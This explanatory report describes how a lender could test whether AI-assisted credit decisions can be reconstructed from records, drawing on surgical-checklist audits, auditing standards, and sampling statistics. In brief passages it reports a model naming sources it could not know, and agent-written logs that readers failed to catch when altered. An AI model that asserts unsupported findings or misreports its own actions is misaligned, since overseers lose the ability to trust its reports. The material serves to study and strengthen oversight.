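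The 75% also depends on the mix of cases. If half of them had been intact instead of one in eight, the same trace check would have been wrong in about 43% of cases. The lender therefore can't use the benchmark to work out how many of its own files would pass wrongly. The benchmark does show that checking whether a record exists can't detect missing content, and a dashboard that turns green for every case with a log entry checks only whether a record exists.

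### Ticked boxes in the operating room

None of the measures so far test whether the contents of a field are true. To find out whether somebody did the work that a filled field records, researchers need an independent record of what happened, such as video from an operating room.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video of the same 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021. The hospital's version of the WHO checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off in the electronic record. When watching the video, the researchers counted an item as done if at least one person said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. On average, the record showed 89% of items as completed and the video showed 47%.

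| Item | Done on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the procedure before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Confirming the patient's identity on arrival | 100% | 87% |
| Counting needles, instruments and sponges at the end | 42% | 100% |
| Introducing the team | 7% | 96% |
| Checking the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen | 2% | 80% |

(The sponge count is a share of the operations in which the team, or the record, completed the final stage of the checklist at all.)

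The strict definition explains part of the gap. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter without saying so. They had counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to meet the definition. The team introductions are the clearest evidence that the record was inaccurate, because people can't introduce themselves silently. Teams introduced themselves in 3 operations but were recorded as doing so in 43.

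At least six records also described a final stage that never took place, since that stage was missing from nine operations on video but from only three in the record. Staff confirmed every patient's identity on arrival, but in six cases the nurse left the box for that check empty.

In 31 of the 45 records, the same 12 of the first stage's 15 items were always ticked. One of them was the display of all essential images, which the video showed in only one operation. Nurses seem to have ticked many boxes together instead of one by one as each check happened. The record doesn't store times for individual items, so a reviewer couldn't confirm this.

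This was one operating room, where the cameras had been in use for almost a year. Other studies found gaps of different sizes. Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells the recording system and has an interest in showing that written records are unreliable, summarises a study of the pause before the first cut. Staff reported 95.5% of the items as complete, but the video showed 46.8%. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, an American hospital had reported 97.6% compliance, but audio recordings showed that the checklist was executed precisely 73.6% of the time.

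Interviews and observation help explain how a surgical checklist can be marked complete when the checks weren't done properly. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* reports that several hospital staff said colleagues marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, an observer watched a nurse fill in the form during an operation while speaking to almost nobody. At the British hospitals in that study, the forms were always complete, though staff were sometimes distracted or absent during the checks.

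A Swiss hospital did much better. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that teams completed most items in 96–100% of the 72 observed pauses before the first cut. But the observers were in the room, and team members openly acknowledged them in about a fifth of all observations. People will probably use a checklist when they know someone is watching whether they do.

None of these checklists involved AI, and the percentages don't apply to the lender. The tasks also differ, since a nurse ticks boxes for what other people say and an underwriter records her own reasons. The lender's closest equivalent would be a box labelled "documents checked", which takes one click whether or not the underwriter opened them. A specific sentence about parental leave is harder to write without reading the documents. Completeness is therefore weaker evidence of the work done when more of the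 record consists of ticks and codes.

### When completeness becomes a target

Suppose only 70% of the lender's overrides have an entry in the reason field, and management sets a target of 98%. If it makes the field mandatory, the 240 blanks become entries such as "ok" or "see file".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides with something in the reason field | 560 of 800 (70%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
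| Overrides with a specific reason | 200 | 200 |
| Specific reasons as a share of filled fields | 36% | 25% |

The metric has reached its maximum, but the files are slightly worse than before. Previously, the reviewer could see from a blank field that nobody had written a reason. Now the reviewer has to read all 800 entries to find the 200 that contain only filler. The underwriters also spend a few seconds on each filler entry, which they could have used to write a real reason in a difficult case.

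Organisations and their managers can manipulate such a number, as can staff under pressure. Solozobov expects organisations to rate themselves only on the properties that an audit won't test, to quote whichever threshold is easiest to meet, and to collect many kinds of record for show. The lender's managers could also remove the reason for acceptances from the list of required fields, which would affect case completeness as shown above.

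A number like this can also mislead researchers. Ontario made the surgical checklist mandatory, and 101 hospitals there reported using it in 98% of operations. A comparison of the three months before and after found no effect on complications or deaths. Møller and colleagues recount that critics objected that the 98% was self-reported, the hospitals had no formal training and the period was short. If teams were ticking boxes as they did in Copenhagen, the study didn't really test the checklist. Nobody can tell from the reported figure alone whether the checklist failed or the teams didn't use it.

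Completeness is still worth measuring. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* cites a study by van Klei and colleagues in which the odds of dying around the time of surgery were 56% lower when the checklist was complete. With an incomplete checklist there was no clear difference. Completeness therefore seems to have been informative, even though it only showed that somebody had ticked the boxes. Completing the checklist may not have caused the lower odds of death, since a team trying to save a bleeding patient has less time for paperwork and that patient is more likely to die.

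Completeness is also easy to calculate for every case, every day. If a software update stops the lender's scoring service from writing the model version, completeness for that field drops from 100% to 0%, and an alarm can go off before the next morning. The metric is far more trustworthy for fields filled in automatically than for those filled in by people, who may enter filler to please a manager.

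When people write the reasons for a decision themselves, a completeness figure is mainly useful for finding gaps. A blank field is a good sign that something is missing, unless the reason is recorded elsewhere in the file, but a filled field proves very little. A low figure, if accurate, can also prompt improvement. Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, describe a hospital in Adelaide that raised its use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63% in five rounds of changes. Brown and colleagues warn that hospitals relying only on audits of paper records can remain unaware of serious safety problems.

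The lender should therefore set a strict target for the fields that software writes and no target for the reason field. It could include "no reason recorded" as an option in the reason field so that an underwriter in a hurry doesn't have to invent one. It would learn more about the reasons by having someone who had no part in the decisions read a few dozen files each month than by calculating a completeness figure for all 800.

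## The reconstruction test, step by step

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires an audit file to contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

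In a reconstruction test, someone who had no part in an AI-assisted decision tries to establish what happened and why, using only the records.

### What auditors have to write down

The PCAOB took the idea from American government auditing, where outside reviewers had long checked the files, according to the appendix to its *AS 1215* (2004). Some firms argued that only a partner with many years of experience could follow a whole audit, but the board settled for a reader who understands auditing reasonably well and has studied the company's industry. For the lender, the equivalent reader knows consumer lending but has never heard of the applicant.

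The board also considered adopting a California rule under which a missing record creates a presumption that nobody did the work. It dropped the presumption after objections about its effect on court cases, but auditors whose papers are missing must still prove with other persuasive evidence that they did the work. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough by itself.

Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their conclusions, and document steps more fully when they require more judgement. Under those rules, the model's advice to decline would have to stay in the parental-leave loan file, and an override would need a fuller note than a routine acceptance.

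A signature adds little to such a file. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) deals with managers who review figures, for example by comparing a branch's expenses with its budget every month. It warns that checking for the manager's sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". An auditor should instead pick some of the reviews, obtain the information the manager had, redo the comparison, and see whether it turns up the same discrepancies. The underwriter's click at 10:51 is also a sign-off. It proves that somebody with her login approved the loan, but not that she read the employer's letter.

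These rules apply to audits that take weeks. The lender can't produce that much paperwork, but it can follow the rules' idea of writing for a reader who wasn't there.

### The proof drill

Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a short exercise of this kind in The Regulatory Review in March 2026. In a "proof drill", a team from several departments takes one recent case that an AI system influenced and assembles a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point and would adjust the limit to the risk. The file has to contain four kinds of evidence:

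- what happened, including the input, the output, the action and any human edits, all with times
- what system was running, including the model's identifier, its instructions, its main settings and the approval of any major change
- which inputs mattered most to the outcome, and where they came from
- who was responsible, what checks took place, and why anyone changed the system afterwards

Bouzoukas treats a team's failure to produce the file in time as a sign of a weak control, not proof of wrongdoing. The organisation names someone to fix the gap and then repeats the drill.

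The drill takes little effort and would quickly show whether the lender can find its own records. It is a weaker test of whether an outsider could understand them, because the proposal doesn't exclude the underwriter from the team that assembles the file, and none of the four kinds of evidence explicitly includes her reason for overriding the model. A recent case is also easier to reconstruct than one disputed long after the decision. If the lender deletes a log after six months, it would still be available for the drill, but not for a complaint made after fourteen months.

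Bouzoukas borrows his reasoning from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preparing for computer emergencies. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. In a tabletop exercise, staff discuss what they would do. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulation. A test uses numbers to measure whether a system works under conditions as close as possible to real ones.

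A head of compliance explaining in a meeting how she would find a loan file is a tabletop exercise, and it would probably go well at almost any lender. Retrieving a real file within a time limit is much closer to a test. Grance and colleagues also divide each event into design, preparation of the documents, the event itself, and an evaluation that ends in a written report. Their guide doesn't cover decision records, but this order is useful here because the lender has to write its questions and pass marks before anyone sees a file.

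### Drawing the cases and freezing the records

The lender first has to define which decisions the test covers. Bouzoukas would count a case if the AI output changed a consequential step compared with the usual process. That could exclude the parental-leave loan, since the underwriter approved it despite the model. A safer definition covers every decision for which the software showed an underwriter a score, whether or not she followed it.

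Someone outside the lending department, such as an internal auditor, then draws the cases at random from the list of loans paid out and rejection letters sent. Drawing from the files instead would miss any decision that left no file. Some cases should be old enough to show whether records survive.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor copies every system's records for the whole period and stores a hash of each copy, so that nobody can improve a file after learning that it is in the sample. Audit firms work under a similar rule. Under the amended AS 1215, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, they have 14 days after releasing a report to close the file, down from 45 in the 2004 version. After that they may not remove anything, and every addition must carry a date, a name and a reason.

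Timing starts when the records staff receive the case numbers, and they then assemble the files from the frozen copies. The underwriter who made the decision and her manager are not allowed to help. Other colleagues can open a system for the readers but are not allowed to explain what an entry means, because an investigator two years later might have nobody to ask.

### Fixed questions

Every reader answers the same questions about every case, and the choice of questions strongly affects the result. For example, *Brain API* (2026) compares a detailed decision record with an ordinary log, using six questions an auditor might ask about software that decides which service should handle an AI agent's request. The detailed record contained answers to all six, but the log showed only whether the software had admitted the request and why it had rejected an alternative.

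Some of the other questions were about options that the program behind the log never receives, so the log could not have contained the answers. In the published example, the detailed record also lacked one of the seven items that the design calls for and had only parts of three others, but it still got full marks because none of the six questions required those items.

The lender should therefore start from what applicants, regulators and its own managers are likely to ask. One easily forgotten question is what the underwriter saw. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician had on the screen when overriding an AI system. A commenter, Royce Priem, replied that this information is lost unless it was recorded at the time.

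It also helps to ask what would have changed the decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given regardless of the content. He wants every important decision to come with the condition that would have changed it. Unlike "See file", the note "Approved because the letter confirms full salary" at least implies such a condition, since a letter confirming half the salary should have led to a refusal.

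### Established, inferred or impossible

Two readers work separately and cite a record for each answer. They then label it in one of three ways:

- **Established** means that a record from the time of the decision states the answer.
- **Inferred** means that the records make one answer clearly more likely than the others without stating it.
- **Impossible** means that the records don't allow an answer, or contradict each other.

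The lender has to tell readers in advance that correctly writing "impossible" counts as good work and shows a problem with the file, because people who are asked a question usually feel that they should answer it.

Language models do the same. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models the records of a simulated banking agent. The agent had noted its sources with labels such as "in-3", and the models had to identify the document each label referred to. In one condition, the researchers withheld the table that links labels to documents. This made the question impossible to answer in 28 cases, but Sonnet, one of the two models, still named a source in 26 of them.

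Sonnet guessed correctly in 22 of the 26, and a scorer with the full records would have marked those answers correct. Yun and colleagues therefore score separately whether an answer is true and whether the reader's records support it. They also point out that agreement between two readers doesn't make up for a missing record, because both may have made the same guess.

At the lender, a third person should open every cited record and check that it contains the answer. If it doesn't, they should downgrade the label from "established" to "inferred" or "impossible". They should also record contradictions separately from gaps, because the two need different repairs. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which checks AI companions' claims about themselves against their logs and source code, likewise separates "contradicted" from "unresolved".

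### The parental-leave loan, with two different files

Suppose the lender tests the same override twice, once with a good file and once with a bad one. Both files have every required field filled in. In the good file, the underwriter wrote "low average due to parental leave, letter confirms full salary". In the bad file, the reason is "07: other" with the text "see file", and the model version is "current".

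| Question | Good file | Filled-in but useless file |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the model receive? | Established | Established |
| What did it recommend? | Established: 31%, decline | Established: 31%, decline |
| Which version and cut-off applied? | Established | Impossible: "current" could be any version |
| What did the underwriter see? | Established: saved screen, letter opened at 10:44 | Impossible: no system saved the screen |
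| What did she decide, and when? | Established: approval at 10:51 | Established: approval at 10:51 |
| Who decided, with what authority? | Established | Established |
| Why did she override the model? | Established: the note | Impossible |
| What evidence supported the reason? | Established: the employer's letter | Impossible |
| What would have changed the decision? | Inferred: a letter showing lower pay | Impossible |

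The good file gets eight answers established and one inferred. The useless one gets four established, all of them about things that software recorded.

The readers disagreed at first about the reason in the useless file. One found the employer's letter in the archive and wrote "inferred: parental leave". The other wrote "impossible", because the applicant had repaid an earlier loan on time, which could explain the approval just as well. The third person sided with the second reader. The first reader's answer happened to be true, but it was the kind of lucky guess that Yun and colleagues warn about.

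Four out of nine is 44%, but this average doesn't show the most important gap. The lender should decide beforehand what every file must record. If that is the decision, the person, the reason and the evidence, the good file passes and the useless one fails.

The file fails despite its many correct entries, and courts can be just as strict. Lumbroso cites a 1980 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge "did not set forth how he estimated" the sum he had awarded.

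### How far two readers agree

If two competent people read the same file and reach different conclusions, the file is unclear or the labels are. The lender should count their agreement before they discuss anything. Take the question about the reason, on 50 invented files:

| | Reader B: established | Reader B: inferred | Reader B: impossible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: established** | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
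| **Reader A: inferred** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| **Reader A: impossible** | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| **Total** | 22 | 10 | 18 | 50 |

They gave the same label to 18 + 6 + 13 = 37 files, or 74%. Some of that would happen by chance even if neither had read anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, one multiplies the two readers' totals for each label, adds the products and divides the sum by the square of the number of files. Here that is (20 × 22 + 15 × 10 + 15 × 18) ÷ 2,500, or 34.4%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.344) ÷ 0.656, or about 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

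The table is more informative than the 0.60 because it shows that every disagreement involves the label "inferred". The readers therefore need a clearer rule about when a guess is good enough.

When nearly all answers are the same, kappa can be low even though the readers agree on most files. Suppose both readers call the responsible person "established" in 49 of 50 files, but each makes an exception for a different file. They agree on 96% of the files, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The lender should therefore report both percent agreement and kappa for each question. If the questions are combined, high agreement on easy ones about times and staff numbers will hide disagreement about reasons.

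The two readers also disagree if they choose the same label but give different answers, such as when both write "established" but one says the reason was parental leave and the other says it was the earlier loan. Until the third person has settled a disagreement, the lower label should count, because a real investigator might do no better than the less successful reader.

### Comparing the answers with outside facts

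So far the readers have learned only what the lender's own records contain. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records can mislead someone who wasn't there. The study covered AI coding agents, whose records come from the same program that runs the agent. Five such programs worked on fourteen tasks, and three language models then read the records and answered questions about them.

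The main question was which fault the agent had been working on. Readers answered it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

They were also bad at noticing false records. The researchers removed, changed or invented one entry in each of 115 records.

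| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 49% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 42% |
| Model 3 | 49% | 20% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues made the alterations carefully, so clumsier ones might be easier to spot. Automatic comparison with a second record worked much better. The test environment kept its own list of everything that passed between the program and the model, and comparing against that list caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Giving readers the second record didn't help them name the fault more often, so the comparison has to be a separate step.

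Once the labels are final, the lender's auditor should compare the answers with sources outside the file. The payment system shows whether and when the loan was paid out, the vendor may know which model version was running, and the applicant or employer can supply another copy of the letter. If the letter in the file confirms full salary but the employer's copy shows half that amount, the file was complete but inaccurate.

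There is no outside record of what the underwriter was thinking. The closest check is whether she opened the letter before approving the loan. The auditor can also interview her at this stage, but what she remembers shouldn't raise the score, just as an auditor's oral explanation can't replace missing papers.

### Finding the cause, repairing it and testing again

Every answer that the readers couldn't establish needs a cause, because the repairs are so different.

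| Cause | Example at the lender | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | No system saved the screen | Software team |
| The entry has no content | "See file" | Credit department |
| The record is gone | A log deleted after 30 days | Whoever sets the deletion schedules |
| The record has no link to the case | A summary without a case number | Software team |
| Records contradict each other | Contract both "temporary" and "permanent" | Owners of the two systems |
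| The record arrived too late | The archive took five days | Archive staff |

A gap in the record can have its cause elsewhere in the process. If "see file" appears mostly on busy days, the underwriters need more time per case, and a reminder from the credit department won't help.

Nobody can properly repair the old file. If the underwriter adds her reason now, the note needs today's date and must not change the score.

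The retest should use new cases decided after the repair. Retesting the same file would only show that somebody had fixed that file. A change that makes the software store the real version number can be retested the next day, but a change in how underwriters write their notes needs at least several weeks of ordinary work before the retest.

### Staff who remember the case

In a small office, a reader may remember the applicant who had just come back from parental leave and fill gaps in the record from memory without noticing. Choosing readers from another branch mostly solves this, and the lender can replace anyone who recognises a case. The citation rule covers the remaining cases, because a reader who remembers the reason but can't point to a record of it must not write "established". A firm with only three underwriters will probably have to pay an outsider to do the reading.

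### Readers who invent a plausible story

This is the most serious weakness, because an experienced underwriter can think of a sensible reason for almost any approval. Citations help, but someone can still cite the employer's letter for a reason the original underwriter never had.

The best protection is to plant files with known gaps. The auditor copies a few good files, removes the note that gives the reason, and mixes the copies in with the other files. If a reader still reports the reason as established, the auditor knows that the reader is guessing and should discount that reader's other answers. Yun and colleagues did much the same when they withheld the table from their models.

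Lumbroso proposes a stricter check, in which a reader who has only the record must predict whether a particular change to the case would have changed the decision. In the parental-leave case, the reader might predict that a letter showing half pay would have led to a refusal and that a different home address would have made no difference. If an AI system made the decision, one can then run the same model on the original and the changed case to test the prediction. Predictions based on a fabricated reason should fail more often, because whoever made it up couldn't know which change would be tested.

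Lumbroso hasn't reported results yet. He notes that this second half of the test was never available for human judges. The lender can't make the underwriter forget the case and decide again. It could look at her decisions on similar applicants, or slip an invented application with half pay into her work. Both are weaker tests, because she may have had another reason for treating those applicants differently.

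### Records that somebody tidies up after the draw

Auditors have done this even though it can end their careers, and a lender's staff would risk much less. According to the PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*, the board has sanctioned firms and individuals for deleting, adding or altering documents, and in 2016 its staff warned about alterations in connection with inspections. The penalties have included revoking a firm's registration and barring people from auditing for registered firms, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns Auditors against Improperly Altering Documents* reports.

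Freezing every file before the draw prevents anyone from changing the files afterward, but it doesn't help with records that were false from the start. When Dai and colleagues made one program leave out a reply or invent a sentence while writing its record, the record's hash chain still passed the check in all 28 runs.

Freezing also doesn't stop anyone from tidying up records just before the end of the month, when they know a draw is coming. The lender's count of late reasons would show such a rush, and keeping the draw date unannounced makes one less likely. If underwriters write better notes on the day of the decision because they expect a test, that is an improvement.

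### A faithful record of a bad decision

Suppose the underwriter had declined the loan and written "recently a parent, will probably take more leave". The readers could answer every question, so the file would pass even though the decision was unfair and quite possibly illegal.

The test checks only the records, so the lender also needs someone with the authority to correct the decision to judge whether it was right. Nobody could have done that without the honest note. But if underwriters learn that frank reasons get them into trouble while vague ones only fail the test, they will write vague ones. The lender should therefore treat a missing reason at least as seriously as a poor one.

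Some unfairness, like the racial gap in New York's bail decisions, shows up only when many files are compared. Lumbroso describes Virginia's system for sentencing nonviolent offenders, in which a ticked box recommended some of them for alternatives to prison. Judges could ignore the recommendation without explaining why, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac later found that Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score.

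### Whether anyone has published results

No organisation or regulator appears to have published results from a test like this on decisions that people made with the help of AI. Bouzoukas reports none from his proof drill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what AI agents decide. Its guidance covers what developers and users should log, but the principle has no test or pass mark.

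Financial regulators have required detailed records for decades, but gaps remain for AI agents. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI agents that trade securities and asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. None of the studies recorded everything needed to do this. They also examined supervisory texts from the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU and elsewhere, and found none that explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions.

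Ren and colleagues propose that auditors sample decisions, try to reproduce them, and report how often they succeed. They also cite a benchmark that shows how difficult this can be even with full logs. When a team of AI agents had failed a task, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%.

The closest measured results therefore come from *Hearsay*, *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* and *Brain API*, which all concern decisions made by software. None tested whether an outsider can recover an underwriter's reasons. A lender that ran the test on its own files and published the scores would apparently be the first to do so.

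## How many cases to draw and what the result shows

In a reconstruction test, a file fails if outside readers can't establish from it who decided what, why and on what evidence. A lender can learn little from one file about the other 9,999 decisions it made that month. How many files it has to test depends mostly on how common failures are.

### The list to draw from

Like the lender, auditors looking for unrecorded sales have to draw their sample from outside the records they are testing. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, and suggests sampling shipping documents instead. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, rejects samples taken from file drawers unless the auditor has established that the drawers hold every item.

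The lender's lists of paid-out loans and rejection letters omit any application that an underwriter set aside and never answered, so a list of incoming applications would be a better source for the sample. A sampled case with no file counts as a failure, which is also how the PCAOB ordinarily treats an item the auditor can't test.

Sampling is a poor way to look for missing files. If 60 of 10,000 decisions have no file, a random sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing the complete list of decisions with the complete list of files finds all 60, so the readers only have to judge the files that exist.

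The draw also has to be random. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large audit firms. Five allowed "haphazard" selection, in which auditors pick items without a system, despite some evidence that people struggle to do this without bias. An auditor in a hurry might skip the thick files without realizing it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes an easy alternative in its *Sampling Methodologies* (2020). The examiner gives every case in a spreadsheet a random number, sorts by that number and takes cases from the top.

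### One drill a month

Suppose 20% of the lender's files would fail. A drill on one random case then misses the problem 80% of the time. With n cases and a failure rate of p, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Files that would fail | 1 case | 12 cases | 59 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 45% |

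If one file in five is useless, a lender that runs one drill a month will therefore almost certainly find at least one failure within a year. If one file in twenty is useless, the lender is slightly more likely than not to find none. These odds don't apply if staff choose the cases themselves.

Finding a failure is also much easier than estimating how common failures are. One failure in twelve cases is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 38%.

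Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that auditors at AI companies check whether researchers can explain work that AI largely did for them. If 25% of such projects would fail the check, 17 random audits a quarter would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits, so they recommend relying more on warning signs when failures are rare.

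### When every file passes

If the lender tests a sample and every file passes, it can't conclude that all its files are good, but it can rule out high failure rates. At a failure rate of p, the chance that n random files all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The lender wants a sample large enough to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Rounded up, this gives 29 files for a failure rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The first three match the numbers the OCC gives its bank examiners.

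After n cases with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. For the twelve monthly drills, the exact formula is better and gives 22%. So the lender could pass every drill for a year even if the decisions in more than a fifth of its files could not be reconstructed.

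The 95% in such a result means that if the failure rate were 5% or higher, a sample of 59 cases would be free of failures at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 5%.

The formula doesn't include the number of decisions, so 59 cases are as informative for a lender with 10 million decisions as for one with 10,000. Only very small groups need fewer. If a firm makes 100 decisions a month and five of the files are bad, 45 cases are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file.

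A reasonably good trail will often fail this test. If 1% of the lender's files are bad, a sample of 59 will contain at least one of them 45% of the time. The lender may then be tempted to draw another 59 and report only the second sample. If 5% of the files were bad, doing this would raise the chance of a clean report from 4.8% to 9.5%. The OCC therefore forbids its examiners to change the tolerated rate or the confidence level after they have selected the cases. The lender should also fix the sample size in advance and report every draw.

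### Three failures in sixty

If three of 60 random files fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 5%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. In a month with 10,000 decisions, between about 100 and 1,400 files could be unusable.

The usual textbook formula gives a different interval:

5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 60) = −0.5% to 10.5%

The interval's lower end is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate, and its upper end is too low. If no file had failed, the formula would have given an interval of 0% to 0%, but 60 files can't show that the failure rate is exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results of AI models. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, which is 1.7% to 13.7% here, and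 consider the exact interval wider than necessary. The difference between the Wilson and exact intervals is too small to matter for the lender.

To halve the width of an interval, the lender needs roughly four times as many cases.

All of this assumes that the auditor draws individual cases from the whole period. Suppose a software fault ruins every file on 5% of the working days in a year. If the auditor draws 20 cases from each of three random days, there is an 86% chance (0.95³) that none of those days is affected. If the auditor instead draws 60 cases from the whole year, the chance of missing the fault is about 5%.

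### What auditors consider enough

| Source | Sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | 60 | Acceptable for a tolerated rate of 5% if no case fails, but not if two or more do |
| OCC | 22 to 459 | Depends on the tolerated rate (10% to 1%) and confidence (90% to 99%) |
| GAO | At least 45 | Minimum for a sample that tests controls |
| Large audit firms | 22 to 59 | Range implied by their answers to Christensen and colleagues |

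By this standard, the lender's three failures in 60 are too many for a tolerated rate of 5%. The estimate is exactly 5%, but the interval extends too far above it. With one failure, the lender would need a sample of 93 to show that the rate is below 5%.

For the lender, 59 files is a more sensible minimum than the audit firms' small samples, because it has little other evidence of whether outsiders can understand its files. Auditors usually combine their samples with other evidence, and the PCAOB suggests a tolerated rate of 10% or more when they do. A sample of 22 clean files rules out a failure rate of 10% with only 90% confidence.

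The firms also disagree on what to do after a failure. Two told Christensen and colleagues that auditors may double the sample and accept the control if they find no more failures. Another said its auditors typically don't double the sample, because they would probably find more. The lender should look for the cause of the failure rather than double the sample.

### Overrides, borderline cases and busy days

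The lender makes 800 overrides among its 10,000 monthly decisions, so a random sample of 240 would include about 19. If 14 of those failed, the interval would run from 49% to 91%, which is too wide to be useful. To solve this, the auditor uses stratified sampling, dividing the list into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each.

The lender might use four groups and draw 60 cases from each. Borderline acceptances have a score close to the cut-off, and a busy day is one when the underwriter handled more than 110 cases. Each case goes in the first group in the table that fits it. For acceptances, the lender counts the model's recommendation as the reason if the log shows that the underwriter opened the documents.

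| Group | Decisions | Failed out of 60 | Rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 800 | 45 | 75% | 600 |
| Borderline acceptances | 1,200 | 12 | 20% | 240 |
| Other acceptances on busy days | 3,000 | 6 | 10% | 300 |
| All other acceptances | 5,000 | 3 | 5% | 250 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **66 of 240** | | **1,390** |

Overrides make up a quarter of the sample but only 8% of the decisions, so the lender has to multiply each group's failure rate by the number of decisions in that group and add up the results. That gives 1,390 failures in 10,000, or 13.9%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 18%. Dividing 66 by 240 would overstate the rate at 27.5%. The PCAOB also requires auditors to project results group by group.

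The interval for overrides alone is now 62% to 85%. About half of the remaining uncertainty in the overall rate comes from the 5,000 ordinary acceptances, even though only three of them failed. If the lender cares mainly about the overall rate, it should draw fewer overrides and more ordinary acceptances.

The lender needs each case's score to sort the cases, but a damaged trail may not contain it. Cases with no recorded score belong in a separate group, because if the auditor left them out, the sample would miss the worst files.

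When a failure can occur in only one group of decisions, drawing cases from that group also takes less work. Suppose 5% of overrides, or 40 cases, lack the approver's name. Those cases are 0.4% of all decisions. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the lender would need to draw 59 cases from the overrides or 748 from all decisions. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) makes the same point about search systems, where it is more efficient to look for missed items only among those the system excluded.

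An auditor may also pick suspicious files by hand, but the results then apply only to those files. In an example from the OCC, examiners choose 24 of 100 commercial loans, including every loan in the two riskiest categories, and find five with the wrong accounting status. Four of the five are from those two categories. The examiners can report five errors in 24 loans, but they cannot conclude that about 21% of the portfolio has the wrong status.

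### Telling a real decline from chance

In the first quarter, three of 60 random files fail, and in the second quarter, eight of 60 do. Chance could easily explain the apparent rise in the failure rate from 5% to 13.3%, though a manager would probably call it a decline in record-keeping.

Bowyer and colleagues give the usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two independent samples:

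√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 60 + 0.133 × 0.867 ÷ 60) = 5.2 percentage points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 10 points either way, so the interval for the 8.3-point difference runs from −2 to 19 points, which includes zero. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but a more exact method wouldn't give clear evidence that the records had got worse. With 240 files each quarter and the same rates, the interval would be 3 to 13 points, and the lender could be fairly sure that they had.

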